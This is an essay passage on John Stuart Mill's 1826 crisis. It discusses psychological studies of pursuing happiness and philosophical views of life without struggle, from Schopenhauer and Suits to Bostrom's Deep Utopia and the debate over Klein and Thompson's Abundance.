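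The same chapter includes a survey of 475 people, who said how much they expected to enjoy New Year's Eve 1999 and, afterwards, how much they had enjoyed it. About 83% were disappointed. Those who had planned a big party fell furthest below their expectations, by 2.4 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.9 for those who had planned nothing. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the survey measured the gap between expected and actual enjoyment. Somebody who expected a ten and got an eight counts as more disappointed than somebody who expected a four and got a four, so the partygoers may still have had the better night.

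Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, ran two studies of American women. In the first, 59 women from the Denver area rated seven statements about how much they valued happiness, such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me". Among those with relatively little recent stress, the women who valued happiness more were less satisfied with life and had more symptoms of depression. There was no such link among the highly stressed women. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a woman who is miserable after a divorce can blame the divorce, but one who is unhappy when her life is going well can only be disappointed in herself.

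The second study was an experiment with 69 women in the analysis. Half read a fake article claiming that the happier people can make themselves feel from moment to moment, the more successful, healthy and popular they are likely to be. The rest read the same article with accurate judgments in place of happiness. Each woman then watched a two-minute film clip of either a figure skater winning a gold medal or a husband coming home to an empty house after his wife's death. The happiness article made no difference to those who saw the sad clip. Among those who saw the skater, the women who had read the happiness article felt less positive than the others and more disappointed with how they felt (3.1 against 1.7 on a nine-point scale).

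Mauss and colleagues concluded that trying to be happy is not harmful in itself. Readers of the happiness article tried harder to feel good whichever film they watched, but only those who watched the skater felt worse than the comparison group. The harm seems to come from judging that one has fallen short. Each group had fewer than twenty women, and the article praised happiness largely as a route to success and popularity, whereas Mill and other hedonists value it for its own sake.

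Later researchers used the seven statements widely. Hansenne (2021) gave them to 683 people and reached the conclusion in the paper's title, *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness, but Prioritizing Positivity is*. People who prioritize positivity arrange their days around things they expect to enjoy, and agree with statements like "I structure my day to maximize my happiness". This is a very direct way to pursue pleasure, and it was associated with greater well-being.

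*Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (Zerwas, Ford and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely explanation. The researchers, including Mauss herself, argue that her original questionnaire mixed two traits. One is aspiring to happiness, which means considering it a very important goal, and the other is being concerned about it, which means judging how happy you are and worrying when the answer is not good enough. One of the old statements, "I would like to be happier than I generally am", may just have picked out unhappy people. The researchers dropped it, wrote two new ones, and advised colleagues to stop using the 2011 version.

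There were five samples, with 1,815 people in all, and well-being was measured in three of them. Concern about happiness had an average correlation of about −0.44 with well-being, and much the same correlation with well-being six months later. For aspiring to happiness, the average was close to zero (−0.05), although people in the Denver sample who aspired more had somewhat more symptoms of depression. In one sample, 159 women also kept a diary for eight days and described the best event of each day. Those who were more concerned about happiness felt worse about their feelings during these events, and this partly accounted for their lower well-being six months later.

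The newer work gives little support to the claim that wanting or planning for happiness makes people less happy. Mill's remark about asking yourself whether you are happy has held up better, at least for people who ask in order to pass judgment. His advice to think of other people may also have some merit. Zerwas and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Russians and East Asians who valued happiness more had greater well-being, apparently because they thought of happiness in more social terms.

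The large studies are correlational, so they don't settle which comes first. People who feel bad have good reason to wonder why. Most of the links remained after controlling for a general tendency to worry, but that doesn't rule out that the bad feelings came first.

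## Happiness in a world with nothing left to reform

During his depression Mill worried about other people's happiness as well as his own. He felt that "the flaw in my life, must be a flaw in life itself", so he also asked what would happen if the reformers succeeded and everyone was free and physically comfortable. Would the pleasures of life, "being no longer kept up by struggle and privation", stop being pleasures?

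This question threatened Mill's politics in a way that the question about his own happiness did not. If everybody ended up as listless as he was that winter, the reforms would prevent a lot of suffering but produce almost no happiness. Mill thought he would stay dejected until he could see a better prospect for mankind. His own case was weak evidence of a flaw in life itself, since he was depressed and most people aren't, but the question is still worth asking.

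In *Is a Life Without Struggle Worth Living?* (New York Times, 2017), the philosopher Adam Etinson traces the whole crisis to this worry about a world without struggle. But in Mill's chapter, he first finds that his own aims no longer appeal to him, and he raises the worry about mankind later, while describing his recovery. Mill also asked about people who are free and comfortable but would still fall ill, quarrel and lose those they love, which is well short of the "perfect world" that Etinson discusses.

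Etinson is right, though, that Mill doesn't make clear why the pleasures would fail. There are at least four possible reasons. Pleasure may need a contrast with something worse. People who have what they want may get bored. New pleasures may run out. Or people may need to feel that something depends on their efforts.

### Contrast and boredom

Etinson suggests that Mill may have feared people would become spoiled, like a child who always gets what she wants and is never satisfied. Psychologists describe a similar effect, the hedonic treadmill, in which people get used to an improvement and drift back toward their old level of satisfaction.

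It is partly true that pleasure depends on contrast with hardship. Few people today take pleasure in not having smallpox. But getting rid of it was still worthwhile, because it spared people the disease whether or not their grandchildren feel grateful. People can also find contrast without serious hardship. Dinner tastes better after a skipped lunch, and a warm kitchen is more pleasant after a walk in the rain.

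The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer gave the classic argument from boredom in 1818. He thought that all desire comes from lacking something, and that lacking something is painful. Getting it ends both the pain and the desire, and the person is then bored until another desire comes along. In the line that Etinson quotes, life swings "like a pendulum between pain and boredom". In a later essay, Schopenhauer imagined a land where roast pigeons fly about and everyone finds a sweetheart right away. He predicted that some of the inhabitants would die of boredom or hang themselves, and that others would start killing one another.

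Mill had almost certainly not read Schopenhauer in 1826, as Etinson says, but the resemblance is plain. Schopenhauer's argument assumes that every pleasure is relief from a lack, but Plato had already pointed out that a pleasant smell can delight someone who was not missing it beforehand. Boredom is itself a desire for something interesting, which a person can satisfy if interesting things exist. People in Schopenhauer's imagined land, where pigeons are plentiful, could relieve their boredom if they also had things like books, which he doesn't mention.

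### How many tunes are there?

Mill's fear that composers would use up all the good melodies is an example of the worry about novelty. Mill thought that the pleasure of a mere tune fades with familiarity, so that a listener must either rest from it or keep finding new tunes. He gave no figures, but a simple count shows how the fear might arise. Take tunes of eight notes, and let each be any of the seven notes of an ordinary scale. There are seven choices for the first note, seven for the second and so on, which makes

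7 × 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 7^8 = 5,764,801 tunes.

Mill thought only a small proportion of combinations of notes were beautiful. If one in a thousand is beautiful, there are fewer than six thousand such tunes of this length, and a few generations of busy composers might well find most of them.

This count leaves out rhythm. If each note can also have one of four lengths, there are 28 possibilities for each note instead of seven, and the total rises to 28^8, or about 378 billion. One in a thousand of those is 378 million tunes, which at four seconds each would take about 48 years to hear without breaks for sleep. The count also leaves out longer tunes, notes outside the scale, harmony, the choice of instruments, and everything a performer adds. But some of the extra tunes add little variety, because tunes that differ by a single note can sound almost the same.

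The number of possible pieces of music of any fixed length is finite, as Mill said. But a listener runs out of music only if she can hear it all in her lifetime, and a child can hear Mozart for the first time however often her grandparents have heard him. By the time he wrote the *Autobiography*, Mill saw that his fear of music running out was slightly comic. He compared himself to the philosophers of Laputa, in *Gulliver's Travels*, who worried that the sun would burn out. He also thought the fear was connected with the best feature of his character, his concern for what would become of mankind.

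### Wordsworth's pleasures and Roebuck's objection

Reading Wordsworth convinced Mill that people could still be happy after the reformers had succeeded. He found in the poems a joy that all human beings could share and that had "no connexion with struggle or imperfection". Wordsworth described the thoughts and feelings that beauty stirs up in people, and Mill, who had spent a winter without feelings, was looking for a way to cultivate them. Descriptions of scenery alone would not have had this effect on him. He thought Walter Scott described scenery better than Wordsworth, and that even a second-rate landscape painting showed it better than any poet could.

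He also believed that every improvement in people's physical or social condition would make these pleasures richer. He doesn't explain why, but it's easy to think of reasons. A weaver who works fourteen hours a day has little time to look at a lake, and may be too tired to care about it. Pleasure in other people's happiness should also grow as they become happier, provided they enjoy something besides one another's pleasure.

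This is a good answer to the fear that pleasure depends on privation. It also helps with the loss of novelty, although Mill had to concede that some delights fade. In Wordsworth's ode "Intimations of Immortality" he found that the poet had also lost the first freshness of youthful enjoyment, but had sought and found compensation in quieter pleasures. Mill therefore expected other delights to replace those that fade.

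Mill exaggerated when he said that the pleasures he found in Wordsworth's poetry had nothing to do with imperfection. Wordsworth wrote about an old beggar, and about a shepherd whose only son turns out badly, and readers are moved partly because these lives are hard. A reformed society might have no beggars, but it would still have sunsets, and people would still grow old and be disappointed by their children, so poets would probably still have enough to write about.

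John Arthur Roebuck, one of Mill's closest friends in the debating society, was not persuaded. He was a man of "action and struggle", as Mill put it, and preferred Byron, whose work he called the poetry of human life, to Wordsworth, whose work he called the poetry of flowers and butterflies. Mill insisted that Roebuck had strong feelings, loved music and painting, and drew landscapes well. But Roebuck found his feelings a nuisance, and thought that cultivating them through the imagination only cultivated illusions.

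Mill replied that a person can feel the beauty of a sunlit cloud intensely and still know that it is water vapour, and act on that knowledge as well as anyone. This answers the charge of illusion well, but it doesn't help someone who likes a fight and would miss having one. Mill called Wordsworth the poet of "quiet and contemplative tastes". Etinson hopes and suspects that everyone can find lasting joy in contemplation, but remarks that this was a convenient discovery for Mill, who was trained from early childhood to sit and think. Mill's experience shows that one person could find such joy, while Roebuck's suggests that others might find a peaceful world rather dull.

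### What is worth having when nothing is wrong

Setiya took up Mill's crisis in his 2017 book *Midlife*, where he introduced the idea of ameliorative value, the value of removing or reducing something bad, such as by curing a toothache or repealing an unjust law. He contrasts it with the value of things worth having even when nothing is wrong, such as a good conversation or a piece of music. If all value were ameliorative, the best a reformer could hope for would be a world without suffering in which nobody had any particular reason to be glad to be alive.

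This distinction is independent of the one between telic activities, which have an end point, and atelic activities, which don't. Nursing the sick is atelic but would lose its purpose in a world without illness, while composing a symphony is telic and would be worth doing even in the best of worlds.

Setiya thinks that Mill's early life contained too much ameliorative value and too little of the kind that doesn't depend on something being wrong, which Wordsworth then supplied. This answers Mill's second question very well, because it explains what people would need once the reforms were complete. It explains the breakdown less convincingly, because Mill already had some things with this other kind of value, such as music, and couldn't enjoy them that winter.

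### Games in utopia

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave an answer that Roebuck would have liked better. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a dialogue whose hero is the idle grasshopper from Aesop's fable. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who wants the ball in the hole could most efficiently carry it there and drop it in, but she accepts a rule against this because the rule makes golf possible.

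The Grasshopper then describes a utopia. Machines produce whatever people want on request. Nobody is ill, lonely or short of love, and scientists have discovered everything there is to know. There is nothing left to produce and nobody needs help, so work and good deeds have no point. The Grasshopper thinks that even art would disappear, since it draws on human hopes and troubles. He concludes that people who didn't have to do anything would play games, and that game-playing is therefore the ideal of existence.

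Suits considers the objection that some people in utopia would still want to work. One might build a house with his own hands, and another might try to solve a scientific problem although he could look up the answer. Suits replies that both would be playing games. The builder could have a house at once, but like a golfer, he chooses a less efficient way because he enjoys the difficulty.

Suits answers the fear that people would have nothing to do, and the games he describes would give people who like struggle as much of it as they want. But he leaves out much of what Mill found in Wordsworth. Someone who watches a sunset isn't overcoming an unnecessary obstacle, and neither are two friends talking over breakfast. Both could go on in a world without problems, so games wouldn't be the only thing left to do.

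Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper worries that many people might find life not worth living if they believed they were only playing games. They would want their houses and discoveries to be really useful. The striving play that Ridge recommends can satisfy someone who also has serious things to do, but it may feel different to someone who has only play.

### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligent machines safely and use them well. In the resulting "solved world", nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, and people can alter human nature as they like. Bostrom's summary of the book doesn't mention Mill, but both he and Mill ask what would make life good once everything people had been working for was done.

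Mill and Bostrom imagine very different worlds. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias were "shallow" by Bostrom's standards. They still have scarcity, sickness and death, but the government distributes goods fairly and everyone gets good health care. Mill's reformed society is of this kind. It would still need doctors, teachers and farm workers, so the fear that nothing would depend on human effort hardly applies to it.

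In Bostrom's world that fear applies to nearly everything. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes two levels of the problem. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work, but people can still train for a race or learn Greek. Bostrom thinks a leisure culture that taught people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts would largely solve the problem. Mill similarly concluded that a good society has to cultivate people's feelings as well as arrange their circumstances. Hammerton finds this part of Bostrom's book especially persuasive.

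In "deep redundancy", even self-improvement loses its practical point. Tiny robots could exercise a person's muscles while she slept, and machines could put a knowledge of Greek directly into her brain. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* adds the case of parents, who might know that an artificial nanny would bring up their child better than they could. People value many activities partly because they are useful, even when they think they value them for their own sake.

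Bostrom replies that people in a solved world could enjoy themselves enormously. Their experience could also be rich, with a finer appreciation of beauty and ideas than anyone has now. They could pursue activities for their own sake. They could adopt goals, or have machines set them challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose". They could also find purposes in their ties to one another. For example, if a grandmother wants a letter that her grandson wrote himself, only he can write it, even though a machine can write a better one.

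Most of the fears behind Mill's second question concern how people would feel, and in Bostrom's solved world technology could change those feelings directly. People could alter their brains so that they never took comfort for granted, never got bored, and enjoyed *Oberon* as much the thousandth time as the first. Mill complained in 1826 that knowing a feeling would make him happy did not give him the feeling. In a solved world he could have the feeling installed, and could make himself happy that all his objects in life had been realized.

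A hedonist about well-being has little reason to object if a man is thrilled for centuries by the same eight notes, as long as the pleasure lasts. Many other people would feel that his life was missing something. Even with better entertainment, he might still wonder what his purpose was, and technology can more easily stop him from caring than give him something that needs doing. Purpose is therefore a harder problem for Bostrom than joy.

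On some theories of meaning, the problem has no solution. Hammerton discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life must be directed toward the good in a way that produces value. If machines can produce all the value, people cannot meet that condition. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates what is good, since a solved world would offer more to appreciate than this one. His own theory of meaning allows for this. Mill reading Wordsworth is a fair example of such appreciation, though Mill returned to his political work afterwards.

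Hammerton has two main objections. The first is that Bostrom suggests pleasure and rich experience might make up for a shortage of meaning but doesn't say how to weigh one against the other, so nobody can tell whether the trade is worth making. The second is that Bostrom shows that one plausible theory allows for meaningful lives in utopia but doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. Both seem right. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) likewise finds Bostrom fairly cautious about endorsing particular features of a utopia, though quite clear that he is dissatisfied with the world as it is. Hammerton adds that many readers will wonder why they should care about such a remote problem. Bostrom thinks they should because civilization may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and because extreme cases help people work out what they value.

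### Mill and the politics of abundance

Mill's crisis also figures in a debate about a much nearer future. In *Abundance* (2025), the American journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that liberals should make it easier to build houses, clean energy and new technology. The book opens with life in 2050, when drones deliver medicines and the flight from New York to London takes two hours. The novelist Christopher Beha replied in *Abundance Is Not Enough*, published in the magazine Compact in March 2026. Beha begins with Mill's question of 1826. He assumes for the sake of argument that the program works and greatly improves everyone's material condition, and asks whether that would be enough.

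Beha thinks it would not. The picture of 2050 disgusts him, partly because the person in it seems to live alone and never sees another human being. He argues that a politics built on growth and efficiency tends to count only the goods they can supply. Americans, he writes, are anxious, isolated and unhappy despite their wealth, less happy than people in many much poorer societies and no happier than Bentham or Mill.

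Some of this goes beyond the evidence. People in a few poorer countries, such as Costa Rica and Mexico, do report higher life satisfaction than Americans, but people in richer countries generally report more. Nobody surveyed Bentham's contemporaries. Beha also says that Mill's life came to a stop when he concluded that a life spent seeking one's own happiness would be empty. But Mill had spent his life seeking reform, and he drew that conclusion while recovering from his depression.

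The comparison still has some force, because Klein and Thompson, like the young Mill, describe improvements in outward circumstances and leave it to the reader to be happy in them. But Mill never treated this as a reason to want the improvements less. He believed they would make the best pleasures richer, and he later argued in Parliament for votes for women. Beha grants that Klein and Thompson deliberately limited themselves to what growth and technology can provide, a reasonable limit for a book about housing and energy policy.

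*On the Liberal Imagination*, an editorial in the literary magazine The Point, makes a similar complaint about *Abundance*. It quotes an exchange from September 2025 in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked Klein how people should live in the rich future he was promising. Klein answered that, as a liberal, he wanted to leave room for different kinds of flourishing and didn't want to tell anyone where to drive their flying car. The editorial accepts that a government should hold back in this way, but not that writers should. Mill similarly argued in *On Liberty* that people should be free to plan their own lives, but told readers in the *Autobiography* what had made his own worth living.
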